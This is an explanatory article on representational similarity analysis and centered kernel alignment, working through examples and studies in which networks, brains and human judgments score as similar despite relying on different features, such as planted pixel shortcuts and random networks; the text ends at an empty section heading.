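# High representational similarity scores reached through different underlying features

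## What RSA and CKA compare, and what they leave out

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA) measure how similarly two systems represent the same set of items. The systems may be two artificial neural networks, a network and a brain region, or a network and a group of people, whose judgments serve as a proxy for their internal representations. Each method produces a single score. Neuroscientists use these scores to compare models with brains, and AI researchers use them to analyse models (*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, 2024). RSA is still among the most common metrics for comparing networks with brain data (*Contravariance Theory*, 2026).

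In 2000 Laakso and Cottrell compared networks of different sizes by how each arranged the same inputs relative to one another. *Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) developed this idea into a general method for relating brain recordings, behaviour and computational models. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed CKA for comparing neural networks.

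### From activity patterns to a similarity matrix

A representation is the pattern of internal activity that a system produces for an item. In a neural network, each unit (an artificial neuron) gives one number per item, and the numbers from all the units in a layer make up the pattern. Recording *p* units while a network processes *n* photographs gives a matrix with *n* rows, one per photograph, and *p* columns, one per unit. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) define a representation as this kind of matrix in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. Each row also gives the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per unit. In *Representational geometry*, Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) treat the arrangement of those points as defining the nature of the representation.

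Two such matrices are hard to compare directly. One network may have 512 units in a layer and another 2,048, with no predefined way to match them. Comparing a model with a brain scan is even harder, because the scan's columns are voxels, small volumes of tissue that match no unit in any model. RSA avoids the problem by comparing distances between items, which can be computed in both systems whatever their units are.

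The experimenter presents the same set of items to both systems and records each system's pattern for each item. Within each system, they then compute the distance between the patterns for every pair of items. A popular distance is one minus the correlation between the two patterns. According to the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, 0 means perfect correlation, 1 means none, and 2 means that one pattern rises exactly where the other falls. Euclidean (straight-line) distance is an alternative. The distances fill a similarity matrix, a table with one row and one column per item. Neuroscientists usually call it a representational dissimilarity matrix because larger entries mean the patterns are less alike. The table is symmetric with zeros down the diagonal, so 92 images yield 92 × 91 / 2 = 4,186 distinct entries.

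The last step is to correlate the entries of one system's matrix with the corresponding entries of the other's. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) recommend a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the pairs from nearest to farthest, because they see little reason to assume that distances in a brain scan increase linearly with distances in a model. A score near 1 means that pairs far apart in one system are also far apart in the other.

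The similarity matrix has rows and columns for items but none for units. It shows which items a system separates and which it groups together, but not which property the system uses to separate them.

### Linear CKA

CKA also compares two similarity matrices, but it builds them from dot products instead of distances. Let *X* be the items-by-units matrix of one system and *Y* that of the other, with the items in the same order. Subtract from every column its own mean, so that each unit's activity averages zero over the items. Linear CKA is then

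CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖²_F / ( ‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖_F × ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖_F )

where ‖·‖_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator looks like a comparison of units, since *Y*ᵀ*X* holds the dot product of every unit in one system with every unit in the other. Kornblith and colleagues use an identity that ties it back to items. The numerator equals the sum of the products of corresponding entries in *XX*ᵀ and *YY*ᵀ, and *XX*ᵀ is a similarity matrix whose entry for two items is the dot product of their rows. So CKA is the overlap of two similarity matrices, divided by the size of each, and it runs from 0 to 1. Other measures of similarity between items can replace the dot product, though one common substitute gave Kornblith and colleagues similar results in most of their experiments. "CKA" below means the linear version.

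CKA can be calculated by hand for two small networks given four photographs: a cat by day, a cat at dusk, an elephant by day and an elephant at dusk. Network A has one unit, with activity 1, 1, −1, −1 across the four. Network B has the same unit plus a second one that separates day from dusk: 1, −1, 1, −1. CKA's numerator is 4² + 0² = 16 and its denominator is 4 × √32, so the score is about 0.71. The score would be 1 if network B lacked the second unit.

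The CKA between A and B stays at 0.71 if all of B's activity is multiplied by ten (uniform scaling) or if B's four points are rotated about the origin, which blends the two units into new ones but keeps every distance and dot product the same. These changes don't affect RSA with Euclidean distance either. But stretching a single unit can change CKA. Tripling the strength of B's day–dusk unit alone lowers its CKA with network A to 0.11.

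Kornblith and colleagues wanted a measure with this mix of tolerance and sensitivity, and they had to defend it against a reasonable alternative. In 2017, Raghu and colleagues had proposed that a similarity measure should ignore every invertible linear change, including uneven stretching. The argument for this is that if a layer's activity *X* becomes *XA*, the next layer can replace its weights *W* with *A*⁻¹*W* and the network's output stays exactly the same, so the similarity score should stay the same too.

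Kornblith and colleagues proved that once a layer has at least as many units as there are items, a measure with this broader tolerance gives the same result for every representation of full rank (one whose rows are linearly independent). The measure would therefore be useless for some layers of convolutional networks, a standard design for image recognition, because those layers have more units than the training set has images. It would also ignore the relative strength of directions of activity, which a measure should keep because networks that start from different random weights end up with similar dominant directions. A measure can ignore rotation, however, because the order in which a network's units are numbered is arbitrary, and reordering them is a kind of rotation in the broad sense that includes reflections. In simple linear cases, rotating the inputs also has no effect on the course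 of training.

These are good reasons for a general-purpose measure, but the original point still holds, because two networks with identical outputs can receive a low CKA score.

### Similarity matrices from human judgments

Researchers can also build a similarity matrix from people's choices, without measuring any internal units. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two, which amounts to choosing the most similar pair. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, gave this task to online workers, using unlabelled photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. The similarity of two objects is the fraction of trials showing both in which people chose them as the most similar pair.

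Whether a person pairs two pictures can depend on the third. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a person might pair a tomato with milk when the third item is a table, since tomato and milk are both food, but perhaps not when the third item is wine, since milk and wine are both drinks. A similarity score calculated over many trials averages across these contexts.

For 48 of the objects, Zheng and colleagues covered all 17,296 possible triplets and could fill in the matrix directly. The full set of 1,854 would need 1.06 billion. They therefore fitted a model that gives each object a short list of non-negative numbers and takes the dot product of two lists as the objects' similarity, *s*. The probability that people pair objects *i* and *j*, leaving *k* as the odd one out, is

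exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / [ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) + exp(*s*ᵢₖ) + exp(*s*ⱼₖ) ].

A model with 49 such numbers per object, fitted to about 1.45 million choices, gave a good estimate of the missing entries. When Zheng and colleagues refitted it without any triplet containing two of the 48 test objects, its predicted similarities still correlated at 0.90 with the measured ones. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) enlarged the collection to 4.70 million choices from 12,340 people, which supported 66 dimensions. It then used RSA to correlate the resulting matrix with matrices from brain recordings. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) uses the same kind of fitted dimensions to bring AI models that handle both images and text closer to human judgment.

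Researchers usually compare a model with human data like these in two ways, and *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) uses both. The first gives the network the odd-one-out task itself. The two images whose patterns in the network have the highest cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two patterns) are treated as the closest pair, and the remaining image counts as the network's choice. The score is the share of triplets on which the network's choice matches the person's. The second is RSA, run on data from a different task in which people drag images around a screen until the distances between them reflect how alike they seem.

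Guessing would match people's choices on a third of triplets, and no model can be expected to reach 100%, because people disagree with each other. Muttenthaler and colleagues put the ceiling at about 67%. Much of the gap between 67% and 100% reflects differences between individuals. When Hebart and colleagues showed the same person a triplet more than once, the choices were consistent about 86% of the time, although the repeats came soon enough to inflate that figure. A pooled human matrix therefore averages over people as well as contexts, and it may not describe any one person very closely.

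### Features, shortcuts and shared abstractions

A feature is a property of the input that a representation varies with. Shape and texture are the standard examples in vision research. A representation varies with shape if the activity pattern changes when a cat's outline changes but its fur stays the same, and with texture if the pattern changes when the fur is replaced by another surface but the outline stays the same. Most representations vary with both to some degree. The two are hard to separate in ordinary photographs because things shaped like cats nearly always have fur.

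A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in a dataset but fails once the dataset's accidental regularities are gone. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images that followed the same pattern. When the positions no longer followed the pattern, its performance dropped to random guessing, because it had learned location and not shape. Counting white pixels would also have passed the first test, since the moons were smaller. A network trained on photographs may similarly classify cows by the grass they usually stand on.

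Texture can be a shortcut in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues describe how standard image classifiers of the time labelled a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant, whereas people go by the outline and call it a cat. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite later work in which larger datasets and altered training images reduced this reliance on texture. The example is still useful because classifying by texture and classifying by outline both give the right answer on almost any ordinary photograph.

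Why it matters which rule a system has learned depends on what one wants to conclude from a high score. One ambitious conclusion concerns the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that many different minds learning about the same world will settle on largely the same abstractions. The hypothesis rests on the idea that most details of a physical system don't affect anything far away. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but the rest of the gearbox depends on little more than the gear's angle of rotation. If physical systems have compact summaries like this, and if human concepts such as "tree" or "car" correspond to them, then an artificial system that learns to predict the world should learn those concepts too. A natural latent is a formal candidate for such a summary. It is a variable that, once known, makes the parts of a system approximately independent, and it can be recovered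 from several different parts.

A high similarity score between a model's representations and human judgments is often taken as evidence that the model and people share an abstraction. This argument first infers from the score that they rely on the same features, then infers from the shared features that they share an abstraction. RSA and CKA are supposed to support the first inference, but the score can be high when the features differ or low when they are the same.

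False agreement is a high score between systems that rely on different features. If network A's single unit responds to outline and another network's single unit responds to skin, both give 1, 1, −1, −1 for the four photographs of cats and elephants. Their similarity matrices are identical and CKA is 1, yet the two networks would disagree about a cat with an elephant's skin. *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* recounts a debate from the 1990s in which the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore raised much the same objection. One person might rate a dog "small" for size and "medium" for speed, while another might rate it "small" for usefulness and "medium" for furriness. The dog has the same position in both spaces, although the two people think of it quite differently.

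False disagreement is a low score between systems that compute the same function or differ only in a minor component. The fall from 0.71 to 0.11 after one unit was stretched is a nearly pure example, because a later layer could undo the stretch exactly. *Contravariance Theory* points out that duplicated units can also distort raw RSA and CKA scores, even though a copy adds no information. More generally, Klabunde and colleagues observe that networks with similar outputs may have quite dissimilar internal representations, although networks whose outputs differ must also differ in their representations at some layer, unless the final layer alone accounts for the gap. A low score between a person and a model is therefore weak evidence that they lack a common abstraction.

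## How different features can produce the same score

RSA and CKA compare systems using only similarity matrices, so two systems that rely on different features get a perfect score whenever those features place the test items at the same distances from one another. Whether the distances match depends on which items the experimenter chose, as an example with four pictures of cats and elephants shows.

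### Shape and texture on ordinary and crossed pictures

Take again two one-unit networks, one responding only to shape and the other only to texture. System A's unit has activity 1 for a cat's outline and −1 for an elephant's, and system B's has 1 for fur and −1 for elephant skin. For two ordinary photographs of cats and two of elephants, the Euclidean distances are:

| Pair of photographs | System A (shape) | System B (texture) |
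|---|---|---|
| Cat and cat | 0 | 0 |
| Cat and elephant (four pairs) | 2 | 2 |
| Elephant and elephant | 0 | 0 |

The two columns match, so RSA is 1, as CKA is.

Now replace the photographs with crossed stimuli, test items in which two features that usually go together vary independently. Each outline appears once with each surface:

| Pair of pictures | System A (shape) | System B (texture) |
|---|---|---|
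| Furry cat and cat with elephant skin | 0 | 2 |
| Furry cat and furry elephant | 2 | 0 |
| Furry cat and elephant with elephant skin | 2 | 2 |
| Cat with elephant skin and furry elephant | 2 | 2 |
| Cat with elephant skin and elephant with elephant skin | 2 | 0 |
| Furry elephant and elephant with elephant skin | 0 | 2 |

Neither system has changed, but RSA is now −0.5. Four of the six pairs are close in one system and far apart in the other, and the remaining two are far apart in both. CKA is 0 because the dot product of the two units' activities, (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1), is 0.

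RSA gives −0.5 here and linear CKA gives 0 because they treat the diagonal of the distance matrix differently. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, showed that linear CKA equals a form of RSA that takes squared Euclidean distances, centres each matrix so that its rows and columns average zero, and compares the results by cosine. Centring uses the whole matrix, including the diagonal, where each picture's distance from itself is 0 in both systems. The usual RSA correlation leaves the diagonal out. Including those four matching zeros raises the score from −0.5 to 0. They matter less in larger sets, and with two pictures of each kind, RSA is −0.17.

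Some researchers take the cosine of the distances without centring them, which gives the four crossed pictures a score of 0.5. This doesn't mean that the systems half agree because, as Williams points out, the uncentred score for three items in two dimensions can't fall below 1/3, however different the systems are.

Most photograph collections lie between the ordinary and the crossed set. For one-unit systems like A and B, CKA is the squared correlation between shape and texture across the test items. Suppose half the images have a cat's shape, half have fur, and the texture matches the shape in 95% of them. The correlation is then 0.9, so CKA is 0.81. If the texture matches in 99% of them, CKA is 0.96. Both scores come from the correlation in the photographs, since the two systems share no features in either case.

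### Second-order confounds

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, call features like these second-order confounds. The distances between items on one feature match those on the other, so a similarity matrix doesn't show which feature a system uses. In their example, one system responds only to the way surfaces reflect light and another only to overall shape. Glossy balloons and light bulbs are alike in both respects, while dogs and light bulbs differ in both, so the two systems' matrices are much the same.

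A shortcut only has to predict the category, but a second-order confound also has to match the distances between categories. Suppose a shape unit has activity 0, 1 and 5 for cats, dogs and cars, and a texture unit has activity 0, 5 and 1. Either unit identifies the category perfectly. But the cat–dog, cat–car and dog–car distances are 1, 5 and 4 for shape and 5, 1 and 4 for texture, which gives an RSA score of −0.85. With two categories there is only one such distance, so almost any shortcut that separates them will match it. Ten categories have 45 distances, and matching them by chance seems unlikely.

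Dujmović and colleagues argue that different features can produce similar distances without luck, because everyday categories are nested. Dogs and cats are both animals, and they are probably closer to each other in shape, colour and texture than either is to an aeroplane or a ship. Features that follow the same hierarchy will tend to match in this way, which makes second-order confounds plausible in ordinary image sets. Dujmović and colleagues also tested the idea on networks with planted shortcuts, but they acknowledge that they have not shown that such a confound explains any published result. Showing this would require identifying the feature responsible, which is difficult in photographs because so many features vary together.

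### Similarity by distance and similarity by angle

Systems A and B respond to different physical properties of a picture. In their simplest demonstration, Dujmović and colleagues instead gave two systems the same two input features and let each system combine them by a different rule. Every object is a point **x** with two coordinates, one for each feature. The first system's similarity for two objects is

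exp( −‖**x**ᵢ − **x**ⱼ‖² / 2σ² ),

which depends only on the straight-line distance between the points and shrinks as they move apart, at a rate set by σ. The second system's similarity is

**x**ᵢ·**x**ⱼ / ( ‖**x**ᵢ‖ ‖**x**ⱼ‖ ),

the cosine of the angle between the two points as viewed from the origin. It ignores how far from the origin they lie. Functions of this kind are known as kernels, and each one equals a dot product between internal patterns, so a table of their values is a similarity matrix like the one CKA uses. The internal patterns themselves are very different. The distance rule corresponds to a space with infinitely many dimensions, and the angle rule places every object on a circle.

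The first sample contains 50 birds and 50 bicycles, in two tight clusters with centres at (1, 8) and (8, 1). The centres are 9.9 units apart, and the angle between them is 76°. Under either rule, items in the same cluster are similar and items in different clusters are dissimilar, so the two matrices correlate strongly.

The second sample contains dogs and aeroplanes, with one cluster centred at (1, 1) and a much looser one at (8, 8). These centres are also 9.9 units apart, but they lie in the same direction from the origin, so only the distance rule separates the clusters. Many items in the cluster at (1, 1) are also so near the origin that two close neighbours can lie in quite different directions from it. The correlation between the matrices is now low.

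Dujmović and colleagues call the strong correlation on birds and bicycles a mimic effect, because two systems that transform their inputs through very different functions end up with similar matrices. They call the drop on dogs and aeroplanes a modulation effect, because the same two systems look similar on one set of inputs and different on another. The pictures of cats and elephants also produce both effects. These examples prove only that the effects are possible, because Dujmović and colleagues chose the kernels and clusters to produce them.

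Some researchers would deny that the high score is a mistake. If the arrangement of points defines the representation, as Kriegeskorte and Kievit hold, two systems with the same matrix have the same representation by definition. Philosophers call this position holism, the view that an internal state gets its meaning from its relations to the system's other states, not from what it corresponds to in the world. Dujmović and colleagues answer that even a holist has to account for the modulation effect. The two kernel systems would have similar representations of birds and bicycles but different representations of dogs and aeroplanes, so no one could call the systems similar without specifying the images. Holism also doesn't help a researcher who wants to know whether a visual system recognises objects by surface or by shape.

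Another defence is that false agreement is possible but rare on hard tasks. *Contravariance Theory* proves a related result for pairs of networks that solve a hard enough task with no spare units, where a task's difficulty is the number of units it forces a layer to use. If a linear map relates the two networks' activity at the final layer, linear maps also relate their activity at earlier layers, and individual units in those earlier layers match one to one. If this holds for real networks, two of them would be very unlikely to reach the same answers through unrelated features.

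But the theorem needs the linear map to hold on all the task's inputs, and a score on a few hundred confounded photographs can't show that it does. Shortcuts also make tasks easier. If texture is enough to label every training image, a network can learn the task without using shape.

### High scores between random networks

Two networks can also get a high similarity score without having learned anything. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, point out that images with similar pixels tend to produce similar activity in the first few layers of almost any network, so the pixel similarities show up in both networks' similarity matrices. They made two random networks from an image classifier by adding separate random noise to all its weights. On 20 small photographs, the first layers of these networks had a CKA of 0.99.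 The original classifier scored only 0.95 against a copy of itself with some further training, although those two should have more in common.

The correction treats each similarity matrix as a multiple of the pixel-similarity matrix plus a remainder. It estimates the multiple by least squares, subtracts it, and computes CKA on the remainder. The random pair then scores 0.43 and the related pair 0.72.

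In a larger test, Cui and colleagues checked how often pairs of separately trained networks scored clearly higher than pairs of random networks. In the fourth of the networks' eight blocks of layers, all 50 trained pairs did so with corrected CKA. With ordinary CKA, either none or 28% did, depending on how the random networks were made. From the fifth block on, no more than 4% did with either version. The correction also works only for a confound that the experimenter can measure, such as pixel similarity, so it cannot remove the effect of a feature that no one has identified.

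CKA can approach 1 even on pure noise if there are too few items relative to units. If two matrices of independent random numbers each have *n* items and *p* units, their expected score is roughly *p*/(*p* + *n*). With 100 items, that is 0.5 for 100 units and 0.99 for 10,000 units. With so many random units, all the items are almost equally far apart in both matrices, so the score is high.

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that shuffling real neural data hardly changes the ordinary centered kernel alignment (CKA) score, even though shuffling destroys any link between the data and the images. A debiased version of CKA, which leaves out each item's similarity to itself, does distinguish the shuffled data from the real data.

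### How CKA weights strong and weak components

CKA can also be misleading when the test items separate the features perfectly well, because it gives strong features far more weight than weak ones. Kornblith and colleagues make this visible by rewriting linear CKA in terms of principal components. The first principal component of a representation is the direction along which the items' patterns vary most. The second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Let λᵢ be the variance along component *i*, and let *u*ᵢ list the items' positions along it, scaled to length 1. Then

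CKA(*X*, *Y*) = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ(*X*) λⱼ(*Y*) ⟨*u*ᵢ(*X*), *u*ⱼ(*Y*)⟩² / ( √Σᵢ λᵢ(*X*)² × √Σⱼ λⱼ(*Y*)² ).

The squared term in angle brackets is the squared correlation between a component of one system and a component of the other. It is 1 if the two components arrange the items identically and 0 if they are unrelated. CKA adds these squared correlations over all pairs of components, weighting each by the product of the two variances. A shared component with ten times the variance of another in both systems therefore counts a hundred times as much.

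Suppose two systems have six components each. They share one component of variance 10, and each has five others of variance 1 that correlate with nothing in the other system. The numerator of CKA is 10 × 10 = 100 and the denominator is 100 + 5 = 105, so CKA is 100/105 ≈ 0.95, even though the systems share only one of their six components.

Now suppose the two representations share the five components of variance 1, but each has its own unrelated component of variance 10. The numerator is 5, and CKA is 5/105 = 0.05, even though five of the six components are identical. The weighting that overstated their similarity in the previous case understates it here. This is a problem because the strongest components don't always matter most for a system's output. A later layer can amplify a component of variance 1 enough for it to determine the answer.

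The weights can be lopsided in practice. In *Geometric Stability*, Raju (2026) removed the strongest component from a representation and compared the result with the original, and CKA dropped from 1 to 0.27. For a deletion like this, CKA is the square root of the fraction of the summed squared variances that remains, so the deleted component must have made up about 93% of that sum.

Kornblith and colleagues wanted large components to count for more. They note that in linear models, gradient descent (the standard training method) learns first along the directions in which the input varies most. They also cite image-generation methods that successfully measure how alike two pictures are by the distance between their representations inside a network, which depends mainly on the large components.

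An older measure, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), leaves out the weights. In the form Kornblith and colleagues analyse, it adds up the same squared correlations and divides by the number of components, which gives 1/6 (0.17) for the first case and 5/6 (0.83) for the second. This is closer to a count of shared features. But CCA becomes useless once units outnumber items, and it counts a component that is barely more than noise as much as any other.

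Raju cites another argument for CKA, that it measures how well the best linear readouts from two systems agree on average over many possible tasks. Even when this average is high, the readouts can still disagree on the particular task a researcher cares about.

### Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance lies between these two extremes. It rotates or reflects one system's points to bring them as close as possible to the other's, then measures the remaining gap. With each unit's activity centred on zero,

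*P*(*X*, *Y*) = min over *Q* of ‖*X* − *YQ*‖_F = √( ‖*X*‖²_F + ‖*Y*‖²_F − 2‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖_* ),

where *Q* is any rotation or reflection and ‖·‖_*, the nuclear norm, is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, recommend the second form because it also works when the systems have different numbers of units. In the case with one shared strong component, the squared distance is 15 + 15 − 2 × 10 = 10, exactly the total variance of the ten unshared components. With five shared weak components it is 20.

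To compare this with CKA, it helps to turn the distance into a score between 0 and 1. Harvey and colleagues proved that the cosine of the angular version of Procrustes distance equals a measure called normalised Bures similarity (NBS):

NBS(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖_* / ( ‖*X*‖_F × ‖*Y*‖_F ).

The numerator adds up the singular values of *X*ᵀ*Y*, whereas CKA's numerator adds up their squares. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, derived what this difference does to individual components. They take a representation and replace the items' positions along one component, *k*, with random noise of the same variance. If there are many items, the noise is nearly uncorrelated with every original component, so component *k* contributes almost nothing to the agreement between the original and the altered version. What remains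 is

CKA ≈ Σ_{i≠k} λᵢ² / Σᵢ λᵢ²  and  NBS ≈ Σ_{i≠k} λᵢ / Σᵢ λᵢ.

Scrambling a component therefore lowers CKA in proportion to the square of that component's variance, and NBS in proportion to the variance itself. Cloos and colleagues scrambled single components in five sets of monkey brain recordings, and the scores closely followed both formulas. They also report an angular Procrustes score, 1 − (2/π) arccos(NBS). The arccosine is very steep near 1, so small mismatches between otherwise similar systems lower this score noticeably.

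For two systems that each have one component of variance 10 and five of variance 1, the measures give:

| What the systems share | CKA | NBS | Angular Procrustes score | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the strong component | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Only the five weak components | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| Everything except one weak component | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

In these examples, NBS is the share of the variance that the systems have in common (10/15, 5/15 and 14/15). It still ranks one shared strong component above five shared weak ones, though by much less than CKA does. Harvey and colleagues found that CKA and NBS can differ by a factor of two or three on the same pair of systems, so their scores aren't interchangeable. They also derived limits on how far apart the two can be, but the limits are loose, especially for representations with many dimensions.

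Changing the weights does not remove second-order confounds. Harvey and colleagues observe that the Procrustes distance between two systems is zero exactly when their Euclidean distance matrices are identical. Systems A and B therefore also match perfectly on the four ordinary photographs by this measure, and NBS falls to 0 only on the crossed pictures.

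## Networks that score as alike because of the test images

Invented units and hand-picked kernels show that false agreement is possible, but not that trained networks produce it. Dujmović and colleagues tested whether trained image classifiers do. So that they would know which feature each network used, they added a small spot to every image, and the spot's position indicated the category. A network could then learn to classify the images by the spot instead of the object.

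The layout of the spots could also create a second-order confound. A convolutional network keeps a rough map of the image through most of its layers, so two spots close together should produce more similar activity than two far apart. In a network that relies on the spots, the distances between categories should therefore follow the distances between spots. The experimenters could move the spots to make the distances between categories match those in another system or differ from them.

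### One pixel per category

Study 2 used VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories of animals and vehicles. Dujmović and colleagues took a VGG-16 that had already learned to classify ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, and trained it further on unmarked CIFAR-10 images. They recorded the activations in its last convolutional layer for 100 test images from each category and calculated the median distance between each pair of categories, which gave them 45 distances to imitate.

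Dujmović and colleagues used a search program that tried random layouts of ten pixel positions and kept those in which the distances between positions correlated above 0.70 with the network's distances. The program then shifted the pixels slightly until the correlation passed 0.90. The same procedure produced layouts whose distances were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the network's. The researchers made ten layouts of each kind and trained networks on images that each had one pixel added at a position from the layout.

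These networks classified marked images perfectly, whatever the layout. Their accuracy fell to around chance (10% for ten categories) on unmarked images. The normally trained network was equally accurate on both kinds of image, so it had not used the pixel.

Dujmović and colleagues used 50 test images for the RSA comparison, the five most typical of each category, because CIFAR-10 images vary so much. On marked images, networks trained with the matching layout scored close to the ceiling against the normal network, about as high as two normally trained networks score against each other. Networks trained with uncorrelated layouts scored much lower, and those with negatively correlated layouts scored lower still. On unmarked images, all the pixel-trained networks scored low, and the layout made no difference.

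All three kinds of network had the same design and training and differed only in the positions of the pixels, yet their scores ranged from near the ceiling to far below it. If the pixel-trained networks had learned about the objects, and only the classifier on top of the last convolutional layer had relied on the pixel, its position shouldn't have affected the scores.

A smaller weakness is that the pixel-trained networks had also started from the ImageNet version of VGG-16, so they might have kept some ordinary visual features. In the next two studies, Dujmović and colleagues trained the marker-reliant networks from random weights to rule this out.

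### Comparisons with macaque and human visual cortex

Study 3 replaced the normal network with recordings from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of two macaques, a late stage of visual processing that is important for recognising objects. The recordings covered 3,200 images in eight categories, including faces, fruits, chairs and planes. Dujmović and colleagues repeated the search for layouts, this time trying to match the distances between categories in the monkeys' neural activity. They used a white patch of 5 × 5 pixels because networks struggled to learn from a single pixel with so few images.

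The patch-trained networks again fell to around chance when the patch was missing. With the patch present and the layout matched to the monkeys, they scored as high against macaque IT as conventional networks trained on ImageNet and the original images, with no significant difference between the two groups (*p* = 0.38). Networks trained with the other layouts scored significantly lower, and every layout gave a low score without the patch.

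This comparison used an 8 × 8 matrix of categories, which has only 28 distances. *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, an earlier version of the same work, also gives results for all 3,200 images, which form more than five million pairs. In those results, the patch-trained networks with the matching layout scored even higher than the conventional ones.

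The monkeys never saw the patches, because the recordings came from the original images. The comparison is artificial in this respect, since both systems see the same items in an ordinary RSA study. But a brain could also ignore a feature that was in the photographs, and a network that relied on that feature could score high in the same way.

A more serious limitation is that the experimenters built the match into the images, using a search program to lay out the patches according to the monkeys' own similarity matrix. Real photographs aren't arranged this way. The experiment therefore shows only that a network learning from the patches preserves the match well enough to equal a conventional network's score.

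In Study 4, Dujmović and colleagues removed that step and compared networks with human IT cortex. The images belonged to six categories: human faces, human bodies, animal faces, animal bodies, natural objects and artificial objects. The researchers placed one pixel per category by hand, based only on the category hierarchy. In one layout, pixels for inanimate things were near the top and pixels for animate things near the bottom, with humans on the left and animals on the right. They made five hierarchical layouts, and others in which they placed each category's pixel at random.

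The networks trained on 818 images marked with a pixel. Dujmović and colleagues compared their responses to 92 further images with a published similarity matrix from human brain scans. Networks trained with hierarchical pixel layouts scored as high against human inferior temporal cortex (IT) as normally trained networks did (*p* = 0.65), while those trained with random layouts scored significantly lower. When the pixel was removed, neither kind could classify the images, and their scores no longer differed.

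In Studies 3 and 4, "as high" means that the tests found no difference between the scores. The tests compared 25 and 30 networks respectively, too few to prove that the scores were equal. The benchmark was a conventional network's score against a brain, which may be well below 1. It is still relevant because researchers had drawn strong conclusions from such scores. Dujmović and colleagues quote a 2015 review by Kriegeskorte, which concluded that networks trained to recognise objects learn representations "highly similar" to those in human and monkey IT. In their own experiments, a network that couldn't recognise any objects had a comparable score.

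Testing on new images, the usual safeguard against overfitting, would not have exposed the problem because the new images had the same marks. Dujmović and colleagues point out that methods such as cross-validation and counterbalancing are of limited use against an unidentified confound that runs through a whole dataset.

### Similarity inherited from the images

Two networks can score as alike even when neither has learned a shortcut. The random networks that Cui and colleagues tested scored as alike because their first layers preserved the similarities between the images' pixels. The scores fell when those similarities were subtracted, a correction called deconfounded CKA.

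Their larger test used RSA as well as CKA to compare 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on ImageNet. The random networks were copies of a trained one, with either heavy noise added to the weights or the weights shuffled within each layer. The table gives the percentage of trained pairs that scored clearly above random pairs, first with the noisy networks as the random baseline and then with the shuffled ones.

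| Block of layers | RSA | Corrected RSA | CKA | Corrected CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18% / 88% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Second | 0% / 28% | 100% / 100% | 94% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Third | 0% / 0% | 0% / 8% | 0% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Fourth | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 28% | 100% / 100% |

Ordinary RSA did worse than ordinary CKA. By the second block, none of the trained pairs scored clearly higher on RSA than the noisy random ones. The correction fixed RSA for two blocks and CKA for four. Beyond that, both failed almost completely, but this may not be a fault of the correction. The two kinds of network were trained on different collections with different categories, so their later layers may really have had little in common.

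Cui and colleagues also checked whether subtracting a simple multiple of pixel similarity was enough, and found that more complicated terms improved the fit only slightly, mainly in deep layers. But the subtraction can remove genuine agreement along with the spurious part, because two networks may share a real feature, such as overall colour, that tracks pixel similarity.

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compared three networks with the same nine-layer design. The first learned to classify CIFAR-10 images in the usual way. The second was trained on the same images with randomly assigned labels, so it could succeed only by memorising each image's label. The third was untrained and still had its random starting weights.

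Averaged over five runs, the normal network's early layers had relatively high CKA with those of both other networks. But the filters in the first two layers, the small patterns that the units detect, looked very different in the three networks. Davari and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on each layer's activity, and the results supported their view that the three networks' features were not equally useful.

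The difference in filters is weaker evidence of false agreement than a planted pixel, because two sets of filters can look nothing alike and still carry much the same information. Even random filters can roughly preserve which images are close together, so the networks may have shared little more than the structure of the images, which would fit Cui and colleagues' explanation. Either way, one of the networks had learned nothing, so the high score was not evidence that they had learned the same things.

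These results don't refute *Contravariance Theory*, which explicitly excludes low-performing networks with random filters. The pixel-trained networks arguably fall outside its scope too, because finding a pixel is an easy task. But a similarity score doesn't show whether the networks being compared meet the theory's conditions.

### Are planted markers too contrived?

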